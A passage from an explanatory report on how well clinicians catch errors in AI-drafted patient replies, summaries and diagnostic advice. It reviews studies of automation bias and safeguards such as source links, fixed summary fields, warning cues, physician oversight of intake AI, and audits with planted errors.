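Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 (65% to 75%) missed the problem in each flawed draft. The draft about the child was among the most often missed, with only five physicians flagging its problem. On average, physicians missed about two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one corrected all four.

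Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft unchanged. At least 13 missed the error in each draft, so at least four edited it but left the error in. A clinic therefore can't treat an edited draft as proof that someone reviewed its content.

Many of the physicians probably had no particular reason to doubt the draft. Lack of access or knowledge doesn't easily explain these results, because the child had textbook signs of ketoacidosis, which a primary care physician should know. Medical Economics mentions several possible causes, including fatigue from a heavy workload and a tendency to stop considering other diagnoses once the AI's answer seems plausible.

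The physicians didn't seem to notice how much they had missed. In a survey after the task, 95% agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 80% that they reduced mental workload, 75% that they were safe to use, and 70% that they were accurate. Yet nineteen of the twenty had sent at least one reply with an error in it to an invented patient, including at least 14 of the 15 who rated the drafts safe. A clinic that asks its staff whether they are checking drafts well enough will probably get an overly optimistic answer.

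The study is small, so its miss rates are uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval around 13 out of 20 runs from about 43% to 82%. Four errors are also too few to compare kinds of error. At least 13 physicians missed the misspelled medicine, which was visible on the screen, so the study doesn't confirm that omissions are harder to catch.

It is unclear which way the simulation biased the results. The physicians may have been less careful because no real patient would suffer from a bad reply, or more careful because they knew researchers would examine their edits. Errors appeared in 4 of the 18 drafts (22%), probably a much higher rate than in practice. Even so, the researchers suggest that the many sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant.

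### What happened to physicians trained in AI

Physicians who understand how language models fail might review the models' output more carefully. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

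Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were free of errors for 22 physicians and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other 22. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the tool. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

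| Measure | Error-free advice | Advice with errors | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These scores appear to average all six cases, but only three contained an error. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the differences on the cases with errors were about twice as large, roughly 28 and 37 points.

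The comparison group received correct advice rather than none. Part of the difference between the groups therefore comes from the benefit of correct advice, and we can't tell from the trial whether a physician with flawed advice does worse than one working alone. The trial also had no untrained group, so training may have helped a good deal, even though trained physicians were still vulnerable to flawed advice.

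The results come from a preprint, and half the cases in the flawed group contained an error, a higher rate than any clinic would accept for long. GPT-4o is now an old model, but its age matters less than usual because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. Readers would have no more warning of the same mistake from a newer model if the prose were equally fluent. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians who saw cues about the advice's likely accuracy did better than those who saw the advice alone.

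Experience seems to protect clinicians somewhat from the tool's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

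### How many harmful errors get through

These miss rates can be used to estimate how much protection a clinician's review gives. Suppose clinicians rely on N outputs, a share e of the outputs contain a harmful error, and clinicians miss a share m of those errors. Then N × e × m harmful errors get through.

If the rate of harmful errors (e) is 2%, 1,000 outputs will contain 20 harmful errors. If clinicians miss 65% to 75% of them (m), as in the Biro study, 13 to 15 will get through. The 2% is an assumption, since published error rates for summaries and drafts vary widely and include many errors that would harm nobody.

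| Harmful-error rate (e) | Miss rate (m) | Harmful errors in 1,000 outputs | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% (no review) | 20 | 20 |
| 2% | 75% | 20 | 15 |
| 2% | 65% | 20 | 13 |
| 1% | 100% (no review) | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| 1% | 65% | 10 | 6.5 |

At these miss rates, review removes only five to seven of the 20 errors. An unreviewed tool with a 1.3% error rate would let through about as many errors as a tool with a 2% rate under the better review. Halving the tool's harmful errors would protect patients more than review of this quality does.

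A family doctor who receives about twenty messages a day gets 1,000 in fifty days. For drafts, N should include only those that clinicians use. If they use about a fifth, as at the New York health system described earlier, two or three harmful errors would get through per 1,000 drafts instead of 13 to 15. The number may be even lower if, as the Stanford results suggest, clinicians tend to use the better drafts. No similar reduction applies to summaries, because a clinician relies on every summary she reads unless she also opens the messages.

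If clinicians check a share c of outputs and their checks find a share d of the errors in them, the miss rate is m = 1 − c × d. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a large Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI at least weekly to write clinical documents. These users reported checking an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line. Assuming errors were equally common in the outputs they skipped, about 30% of errors would get through even if their checks were perfect, and 65% would if their checks found only half the errors.

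Most of these users had chosen a consumer chatbot, usually ChatGPT. People may overstate how carefully they check. Those who trusted the output more tended to check less of it, though the correlation was modest. Checking does catch some errors, since 64.3% of users had come across at least one that was clinically relevant, but users couldn't report the errors they had missed.

### Why rarer errors may be missed more often

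Research on other kinds of checking suggests that clinicians will miss a larger share of a tool's errors as the tool improves and errors become rarer. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. They spread these over nine months, so that only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 images in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the laboratory. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in normal work.

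Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how much evidence people require before calling a case positive. Someone who rarely finds a target requires more evidence and stops searching sooner. This also produces fewer false alarms, which did fall in normal work, although not by a statistically significant amount. The response is often sensible, since most odd-looking things turn out to be nothing.

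The researchers acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. Radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study, but if motivation had mattered most, they should have done better on patients they believed were real. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports the same pattern among people who label data for AI systems. Their miss rates fell and their false alarms rose as targets became more common. In one experiment, they missed more than half the targets when only 10% of items contained one.

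Reading a summary differs from searching an image, and no study described here varies how often AI summaries are wrong and counts the errors clinicians miss. Still, a clinician who has found nothing wrong in a hundred summaries has little reason to open the messages behind the next one. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes people as least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending. A primary care doctor who clears her inbox in the evening may meet all three conditions. The article also cites reports that people defer to a machine most when it advises that a case is normal. In the thread, the equivalent would be a summary that gave the prescriber no cause for concern.

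The best results for human review come from a setting where errors were very common. According to *For the record*, review reduced clinically significant errors in notes written by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures count errors in the same way, only about one in eight remained after review. Reviewers who find mistakes in most notes expect to find them in the next one. A clinician who has just seen the patient also remembers much of what the note should say, whereas the prescriber at the heart failure clinic may know the thread only through its summary.

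If clinicians catch 35% of the errors made by a tool with a 2% error rate, they might catch only 10% after a new version halves that rate. The number of errors they miss would then fall from 13 to 9 in every 1,000 outputs, whereas it would fall to 6.5 if they still caught 35%. The new version is still safer, and once the error rate is below 1.3%, fewer errors get through than before even if clinicians catch none. But their review contributes less as the tool improves, so the case for safety depends more on the tool itself.

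### The clinician's own errors

Whether 13 harmful errors in 1,000 outputs is acceptable depends on how many the clinician would have made without the tool. On these assumptions, 1.3% to 1.5% of AI outputs still contain a harmful error after review. The tool therefore helps the patients of a clinician who makes harmful errors in 3% of the replies she writes herself, even though she misses most of its mistakes, but it harms the patients of a clinician whose own rate is 0.5%.

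None of the studies described here measured how often clinicians catch the tool's errors in message replies or thread summaries. In the comparison by Shemtob and colleagues, doctors' and GPT-4's summaries were about equally accurate, and nobody had corrected GPT-4's beforehand. On that evidence, even weak review might make the tool's summaries more accurate than a doctor's. But Stoiacovici and colleagues cite a blinded comparison of 100 hospital discharge summaries in which reviewers considered the AI's and doctors' summaries equal in overall quality, though the AI's contained more errors, mostly omissions, and were rated higher for potential harm.

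An error count also leaves out what the clinician learns by reading the record. A doctor who writes her own summary may forget to mention the old scales but still remember them when she chooses the dose, while a doctor who is given a summary without them doesn't know about them. The same omission can therefore lead to different decisions.

### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians can also reject output that is right. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that suggests how much this may lower their diagnostic scores. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and half could use a language model as well as their usual resources. Physicians with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference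 that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

The physicians with access to the model benefited little from it, although it did much better than they did. Some of them probably saw correct answers and preferred their own. Others may have worded their questions badly and never received the answers the model could have given, so the trial doesn't show how much of the result came from physicians rejecting correct answers. Written cases also suit a language model because somebody has already collected the relevant facts.

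The Qazi trial provides a smaller hint. Physicians in the group with error-free recommendations still got the first-choice diagnosis wrong in 9.5% of cases, though here too some may never have consulted the tool.

A bad experience with a tool can make clinicians more likely to reject its advice. Stoiacovici and colleagues mention research in which people stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it performed better than they did. Suppose a tool reads message 11 and advises the practice to see the patient that day because her breathlessness may mean worsening heart failure. A doctor who has had five false alarms that morning may accept the patient's own explanation instead.

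Most advice from a good tool is correct, so a clinician who is even slightly too suspicious will reject many correct recommendations. If 2% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, 980 are right. A clinician who rejects 5% of those loses 49 correct recommendations, more than the 20 wrong ones she could have caught. The harm depends on what she rejects. Discarding a good draft wastes a few minutes, but ignoring a correct warning about breathlessness could put the patient back in hospital.

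A clinic needs to know how often clinicians reject wrong output and how often they accept correct output. If it counts only missed errors, it could improve its figures by teaching clinicians to distrust everything. The Stanford drafts that clinicians chose had fewer errors, which is mildly reassuring. Low use of drafts may therefore reflect good judgement as well as reluctance.

### Time saved and time spent checking

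Clinics adopt these tools largely to save time, but checking the output takes time. Suppose the prescriber needs four minutes to read the twelve messages and half a minute to read the summary. If she acts on the summary alone, she saves three and a half minutes. If she also opens messages 4, 7, 9 and 11, which might take a minute and a half, she saves two minutes. But the flawed summary gave her no reason to open message 9, about the potassium result. To be sure that nothing is missing, she has to read the whole thread as well as the summary, which takes four and a half minutes in total, half a minute longer than without the summary.

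Editing drafts creates the same conflict. Seegmiller and colleagues point out that a clinician who saves time by sending a poor draft unedited puts the patient at risk. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that drafts in real pilots nearly always needed editing before clinicians sent them and tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies.

Faster ways of editing don't ensure that clinicians catch errors. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, writing some answers from scratch, editing some AI drafts directly, and revising others by telling the model what to change. Direct editing was precise but took more effort than instructing the model, which introduced errors. Much of the editing adapted generally accurate answers to local practice and patients' expectations.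 A doctor can therefore spend a lot of time on a draft without checking its facts.

AI-drafted clinical notes also take time to correct. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each one. That may still be quicker than writing a note from scratch, but clinics have to subtract the editing time from any time saving the vendor advertises.

A sensible compromise is to check more when more is at stake. This works if the prescriber knows the stakes before she reads the summary. When she is asked to adjust the diuretic, she already knows that the decision is risky. But when she is looking through the morning's summaries to decide whom to ring, she relies on them to identify the patients at risk. If the summary of this thread omits the breathlessness, it will seem safe to leave the patient's messages unread.

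Clinics may also book more patients into the time they expect the tool to save. In two online threads that Atiku and colleagues analysed, some clinicians predicted that employers would respond to faster documentation by giving them more patients. If a clinic does this before measuring how long checking takes, the extra patients will take up the time clinicians need for it.

### The third premise without added safeguards

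Clinicians can often catch the errors that matter. In the Biro study, one physician corrected all four flawed drafts and five noticed the child's ketoacidosis, so the errors could be caught. Clinicians are probably best at catching false statements they can check against one source, and errors in notes about a patient they have just seen. It is doubtful that they can catch what a summary omits from a thread they haven't read, and they can't catch the errors that matter if they have no time or no access to the messages.

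There is less support for the claim that clinicians catch these errors. Most physicians in the Biro study missed each planted error, and in the Qazi trial physicians with 20 hours of relevant training did worse with flawed advice than with correct advice. The samples are small and the settings artificial, so the true miss rate in a clinic could be well below two-thirds. It could also be higher, since real errors are probably rarer than planted ones and clinicians have more to do in practice than in a study. Without better evidence, a clinic shouldn't assume that ordinary review stops most harmful errors.

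Ordinary review may not correct faulty summaries, so the four-premise argument depends on harmful errors being rare. They may well be rare in drafts about booking a blood test. To cover a change in the diuretic dose, the argument needs evidence about how often thread summaries leave out something like the pending potassium result, and nobody has yet published that figure.

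## Safeguards that make clinical review effective

In the simulation with twenty physicians, about two-thirds of the planted errors got through ordinary review. A clinic can try to catch more by changing what the tool shows, how clinicians approach its output, how work passes between people, and what the organisation measures. A change helps only if it makes clinicians check more outputs or find more of the errors in the ones they check, and some of the most intuitive safeguards do neither.

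### Showing sources, gaps and doubt

Linking each statement in a summary to its source message lets clinicians check it quickly, though the evidence for links is indirect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to AI output more when it was harder to verify, so easier verification should reduce deference. The same review reports that explanations of an AI system's reasoning don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Links may work better than explanations because they lead to text the tool didn't write. But they can make an unchecked summary look checked, and they don't help clinicians find messages the summary left out.

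A summary can keep the attribution in a few words, as in "3 kg gain (daughter, day 2, old scales)", but the safeguard is lost if someone later copies only "3 kg gain" into a referral.

Omissions need a different safeguard, such as a fixed list of facts that the software must report as present or missing. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system along these lines for reports to patients with long-term conditions. The AI arranges medication lists, device readings and a short dialogue with the patient into a draft and notes any missing data. Each section appears beside a chart of the data behind it. The AI can't approve or send anything. A fixed rule also marks a case as urgent if the patient has missed a critical monitoring task, such as a daily blood pressure check, even if the other data looks good.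 In the invented thread, a similar rule for daily weights would have raised an alarm when the readings stopped after the second day.

Three physicians tried the system on 24 cases. They changed an estimated 8.3% of the text, raised one minor concern and found no safety-critical problem. They rated the drafts at 4.86 on a scale where 5 meant as good as their own reports, but they did not find that the system saved time. Zhang and colleagues call this an accountability paradox, because the physicians felt obliged to verify everything however good the drafts were. Thorough checking is good for patient safety, but the researchers planted no errors, so the light editing could mean either that the drafts were sound or that the physicians missed errors.

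*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Decision2Care, a system for emergency and intensive care that records the evidence behind each proposed order. At each step, its model gives a probability to every option on a menu, and fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions. The system writes no free text. For each step, the log keeps the question, the patient information available at that point, and the probabilities. For one patient with appendicitis and an allergy to the antibiotic cefaclor, the system first chose a combination that included ceftriaxone, a related drug. A built-in check flagged the allergy risk, then flagged a second choice and passed a third, and a reviewer can see all three choices.

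The log also lets a reviewer remove a test result, run the step again and see whether the decision changes. This is more informative than a language model's written explanation, which may leave out evidence that affected the decision.

Decision2Care correctly diagnosed 86.5% of cases when tested on records from 546 past emergency admissions. In one run, it rated 269 diagnoses as confident, and 265 of those were right. It flagged the other 277 cases for review, including 67 of the 71 it got wrong. The researchers traced each of the four confident errors to a single imaging report. Without that report, the system diagnosed three of the four cases correctly.

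A flag like this could help clinicians decide which cases to review when time is limited. If they find 80% of the errors in the cases they review carefully, reviewing the flagged half would catch about 54 of the 71 errors, compared with about 28 for a random half. But the study was retrospective, so no clinician used the log or the flags to treat a patient. Diagnostic accuracy was also lower for heart failure, at 64.6%, although only 13 admissions had it. A menu of options also suits orders and diagnoses better than it suits a summary of a daughter's message.

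### Judging first, editing and training

A clinician who has already formed a view can compare it with the tool's output, as she could with Quick Medical Reference, so a wrong suggestion misleads her only if it changes her mind. However, forming a view first may also reduce the benefit of good advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which diagnostic suggestions significantly improved physicians' accuracy if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but had minimal benefit afterwards. Since most advice from a good tool is correct, requiring physicians always to judge first could do more harm than good.

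The rule also fits summaries poorly, because the prescriber can't form a view of a thread she hasn't read. But before opening the summary, she can decide what she needs to know. To change a diuretic, she needs the current dose, the recent weights, the latest potassium and any new symptoms. If the summary doesn't mention potassium, she can notice the omission much more easily because she was looking for it. This habit seems easy and sensible, but none of the studies described here tested it.

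A clinic could also require the prescriber to enter a fact that the summary can't supply, such as the latest potassium value from the laboratory system, before she signs the order. The prescriber in the thread would find that there was no result yet. The form should also ask for the date of the result, because a prescriber could otherwise get around the check by entering last month's value. This check would be more useful than requiring clinicians to edit a draft before sending it, since some physicians in the simulation edited flawed drafts and left the errors in.

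Training is worth providing, but a clinic shouldn't rely on it. The physicians in the Qazi trial had 20 hours of relevant training, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that language models help physicians more when they have also been trained in AI, though its own simulation found signs of overreliance. A clinic also shouldn't give the checking to its least experienced staff just because they are available, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often.

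### A randomised trial of warning cues

A notice that AI can make mistakes appears on both good and bad output, so it doesn't help a clinician decide what to check. A more specific warning could be valuable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which correct AI advice made 223 health professionals far more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

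*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026, reports a randomised trial of such a warning by the team behind the Qazi trial. The participants were 72 physicians trained in AI, which meant at least ten hours of instruction according to the trial's registration. Each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

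The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues, which the researchers call a nudge. One gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, to set realistic expectations. The other was specific to the case and showed a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light. The researchers produced this second cue by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

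Reviewers who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points in the earlier trial, so the cues could plausibly recover a good part of that loss, though the comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and physicians. A gain at the lower end of the interval would make little practical difference.

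The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The average also doesn't show how physicians did when the traffic light was wrong. A green light on bad advice might make them less careful than they would be with no light. Bad advice could get a green light more often in practice than in the trial, because the researchers inserted the trial's errors deliberately. A second model may spot such errors easily but be less likely to spot a mistake that language models tend to share, such as taking a patient's account of her own anxiety at face value.

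Models checking a summary would need the whole message thread as well as the summary. A model given only the summary could check whether it was plausible, but the flawed summary of the twelve messages is plausible. A model that also had the messages might detect the missing potassium result, but the trial tested diagnostic advice, not summaries.

### An AI that takes the history and leaves the advice to a physician

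Another approach limits the tool's task. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) tests a Google system called g-AMIE that asks patients about their symptoms but must not give them individual medical advice. A second AI component checks each message for a diagnosis or recommendation before the patient sees it, and rewrites it if necessary. After the conversation, the system writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

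A primary care physician reviews the case later. Her screen shows the full conversation next to the note and the draft. She can edit the text and approve it, or refuse to send the advice and ask for a follow-up consultation. She remains responsible for the decision.

Actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios, repeating each one with the AI system g-AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three had to follow the same rule against giving medical advice. g-AMIE followed it in 90.0% of scenarios, about as often as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (91.7%) and more often than the physicians (71.7%). The rule can be hard to apply. When three people labelled individual turns in earlier conversations, they agreed on whether a turn contained medical advice only 80% of the time.

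The overseeing physicians approved the AI's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. Independent physicians then assessed the combined result of intake and oversight, and rated overall quality favourably in 68.3% of the AI's cases, compared with 43.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 35.0% for the early-career physicians. The comparison somewhat favours the AI, because the human groups had not been trained to work by text under such an unusual rule.

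However, the physicians' edits during review improved the quality of the AI's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Independent raters approved of the overseeing physician's decision in just half of the AI's cases. When they disapproved, it was most often because the physician hadn't edited the notes appropriately. Part of this may be a disagreement about style, since many edits shortened the AI's long notes and the raters may have valued the detail. The review did consistently correct statements the AI had made up.

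A reviewer who has the conversation can check the note against it, but she can't learn the answer to a question the AI didn't ask. The AI covered only 64.2% of the warning signs the scenario writers had listed, although a good clinician wouldn't ask about all of them either. In interviews, the overseeing physicians wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient or escalate care. A clinic that copies this design should let the reviewer ask the patient another question without booking a new consultation.

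In an earlier study, oversight took about 60% as long as a full text consultation, so it saved time but was still not quick. The physicians also found it demanding. Because the review happens later, the design suits only patients who can wait. In the thread, such a tool could usefully ask the patient whether her breathlessness is worse when she lies flat and what she weighed that morning, but her answers would have to reach someone the same day.

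*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a related version of the system at a real clinic in Boston, where it took histories from 100 patients up to five days before urgent care appointments. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, which they could then discuss with their clinician. A physician watched every conversation live and had instructions to stop it if she saw a risk of harm to anyone, serious distress or potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked. Nobody had to stop a conversation. After each one, the physician corrected any mistakes with the patient.

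None of the 100 conversations was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be about 3%. Clinic staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care, and the study had no comparison group. Having a physician watch every conversation is a strong safeguard for research, but no clinic could afford to do it routinely. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a larger randomised study as the next step.

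Some randomised evidence comes from a different intake chatbot, which patients used before seeing a specialist. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that software could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly either. This is evidence that physicians weren't simply adopting the chatbot's content, but it is less compelling than the researchers think, because the results would look much the same if the physicians had ignored the chatbot or if its content matched what they would have written anyway.

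### A tool that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, a tool called AI Consult checks clinicians' decisions for mistakes, whereas usually clinicians check the AI's work. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for about three years and often see patients without a doctor. The tool runs in the background as they type. It shows a green tick if it finds no concern, a yellow bell they may ignore, or a red pop-up they must acknowledge before continuing.

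*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given half the clinicians access to the tool. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The reduction in diagnostic errors was equal to one fewer for every 18 visits. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference wasn't significant.

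The study has important limits. The raters saw only the clinicians' notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement may be in the notes and not in the care. OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis. The error rates also imply that about a third of visits without the tool contained a diagnostic error, so the tool had far more errors to catch than it might elsewhere.

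A later trial tested whether the same tool improved patients' outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes no difference. The adjustment matters because some clinics contributed many more patients to one group than to the other. With so few failures in either group, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit.

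Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes the tool as improving clinical decisions. The claim is reasonable, but it rests on what clinicians recorded, and the trial found no improvement in how they prescribed antibiotics or diagnosed high blood pressure. The tool did not noticeably lengthen visits, which had a median of 11 minutes in both groups.

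An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 91.8% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28.4%. Since most of the alerts were appropriate, the main problem was probably that clinicians did too little about correct warnings. The audit covered only red alerts, so it didn't measure how often the tool gave a green tick when a warning was needed.

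Requiring clinicians to acknowledge each red alert achieved very little in Penda's first month. Those clinicians corrected only a slightly larger share of the problems than colleagues who saw no alerts. The correction rate improved after Penda added coaching, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how they ranked on unresolved red alerts.

A clinician can improve her place in that ranking by accepting every alert, including the few that are wrong, so the measure may reduce one kind of error by encouraging automation bias. A fairer measure would count only unresolved alerts that a reviewer had judged correct.

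Michigan Public (2026) describes one case in which a clinical officer heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. She credits AI Consult with helping her act on something she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the defect. The tool could help because she had examined the child and recorded a finding it could use.

### Ownership, escalation and time

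A ban on automatic sending gives a person the chance to read each draft before it reaches a patient, but it doesn't ensure that anyone reads the draft well. It also doesn't prevent or correct wrong labels from a sorting tool.

In distributed care, each person may also assume that someone else is watching. In the thread, the clinic asked for the blood test, the nurse took the sample and the practice booked the review. Any of them could be waiting for another to look up the potassium. Naming one person as the thread's owner removes that doubt, provided someone else takes over when the owner is off duty. A summary could show the owner's name at the top. Naming an owner is ordinary good practice in patient handovers, but the studies described here don't test it with AI tools.

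Escalation rules work best when they don't depend on the tool's judgement. Zhang and colleagues' rule about missed monitoring is a good model, because a missing reading triggers it even if the language model classifies the patient as stable. Similarly, the Boston study set criteria for stopping a conversation, so the supervisor doesn't have to decide on the spot what counts as serious. But simple rules produce false alarms. If a clinic flagged breathlessness in every patient, including those with a cold, staff would soon stop responding. Limiting the rule to people recently in hospital with heart failure would make it far more useful.

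These rules only help if clinicians have time to follow them. In Google's simulation, overseeing a consultation took physicians more than half as long as conducting a full one, and the physicians in Zhang and colleagues' study saved no time. A clinic should therefore measure how long careful review takes and schedule that time before booking more patients.

### What the organisation can measure

Penda found problems that a vendor's accuracy figures would not have revealed, which is a good reason to test a tool locally before relying on it. Early versions raised too many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories. Alerts that appeared when the patient left for the pharmacy came too late, because the clinician had already explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Penda learned only by watching clinicians at work that the tool had become too slow to be useful, and its engineers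 then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

Penda also ran the tool in shadow mode, in which the software produces output but doesn't show it to clinicians. A heart failure clinic could generate summaries this way for a month and compare them with the message threads, without putting any patient at risk. It would need to repeat the test whenever the model changes, since the results apply only to the version it tested.

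Once a tool is in use, the clinic can audit a random sample of its output, but a small sample can miss harmful errors. Before the 2025 study, Penda reviewed 100 cases from an earlier version of AI Consult and found no harmful advice. But if 2% of outputs contain a harmful error, a sample of 100 will contain none about 13% of the time. A clinic would have to examine about 150 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one such error. It should also compare each summary with the full thread, because an auditor who reads only the summary will miss the same omissions as a clinician who does so.

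An audit of output measures the tool's errors, but not whether clinicians catch them. To measure that, a clinic could plant errors in its summaries and count how many clinicians miss, much as Evans and colleagues slipped mammograms with known cancers into radiologists' normal work. With 100 planted errors and a miss rate near 65%, the estimate would be accurate to within about nine percentage points. Planting errors might also keep clinicians alert by making errors less rare. Someone could act on a planted error, so the software must reveal it before an order or message goes out. Staff should also know that the clinic plants errors, even if they don't know when.

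Logs can show whether the prescriber opened messages 4, 7, 9 and 11 before she changed the dose. Opening a message doesn't prove that she read it, but she can't have checked the summary against a message she never opened. Penda's managers could see the tool's inputs, its alerts and the final notes for more than 8,000 model calls a day, which is how they noticed that clinicians were leaving good alerts unresolved.

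Incident reports are a weaker source because they miss errors that nobody notices. Penda's reporting system recorded no case in which the tool's advice directly harmed a patient, which is reassuring about visibly wrong advice. But a prescriber who never learns that a potassium result was pending won't report the summary that omitted it. The London man's false diabetes diagnosis was discovered only because he knew he didn't have the disease.

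The law so far gives clinics little detail on these safeguards. The FDA's guidance on decision support is written for developers, and the EU AI Act's duties for organisations that use these tools are not yet in force.

### A minimum set for the twelve messages

For the invented thread, six safeguards would cover most of what went wrong:

1. The summary has fixed lines for the current diuretic dose, all weights since discharge, the latest potassium and new symptoms. Each line gives the source and date, or states that the record contains nothing.
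2. If the medication list and a newer message disagree about a dose, the summary shows both.
3. A report of breathlessness from a patient recently in hospital with heart failure goes to the heart failure nurse the same day, whatever label the sorting tool gives it.
4. The tool doesn't propose doses or send messages.
5. The prescriber reads the whole thread before she changes a dose.
6. One named person at the clinic owns the thread, including the pending blood test, until the review.

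On the fifth day, the prescriber would then see something like this:

> The clinic reports that the patient has been on 80 mg of furosemide daily since day 3, and the daughter confirms this, but the medication list still shows 40 mg. The daughter reported that the patient's weight was up 3 kg on day 2, measured on old home scales. No weight has been reported since. The nurse said the potassium result was pending on day 4, and there is no result in the record. On day 5, the patient reported being breathless at night and thinks it is nerves.

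This version corrects all five faults in the earlier summary. It still doesn't connect the daughter's question about the repeat prescription with the doubled dose, so a reader wouldn't suspect that the tablets might have run out. No fixed list can anticipate every such connection, so the prescriber should still read the thread before changing the dose. The rule about breathlessness could also fail if the patient had written that she was sleeping in her armchair.

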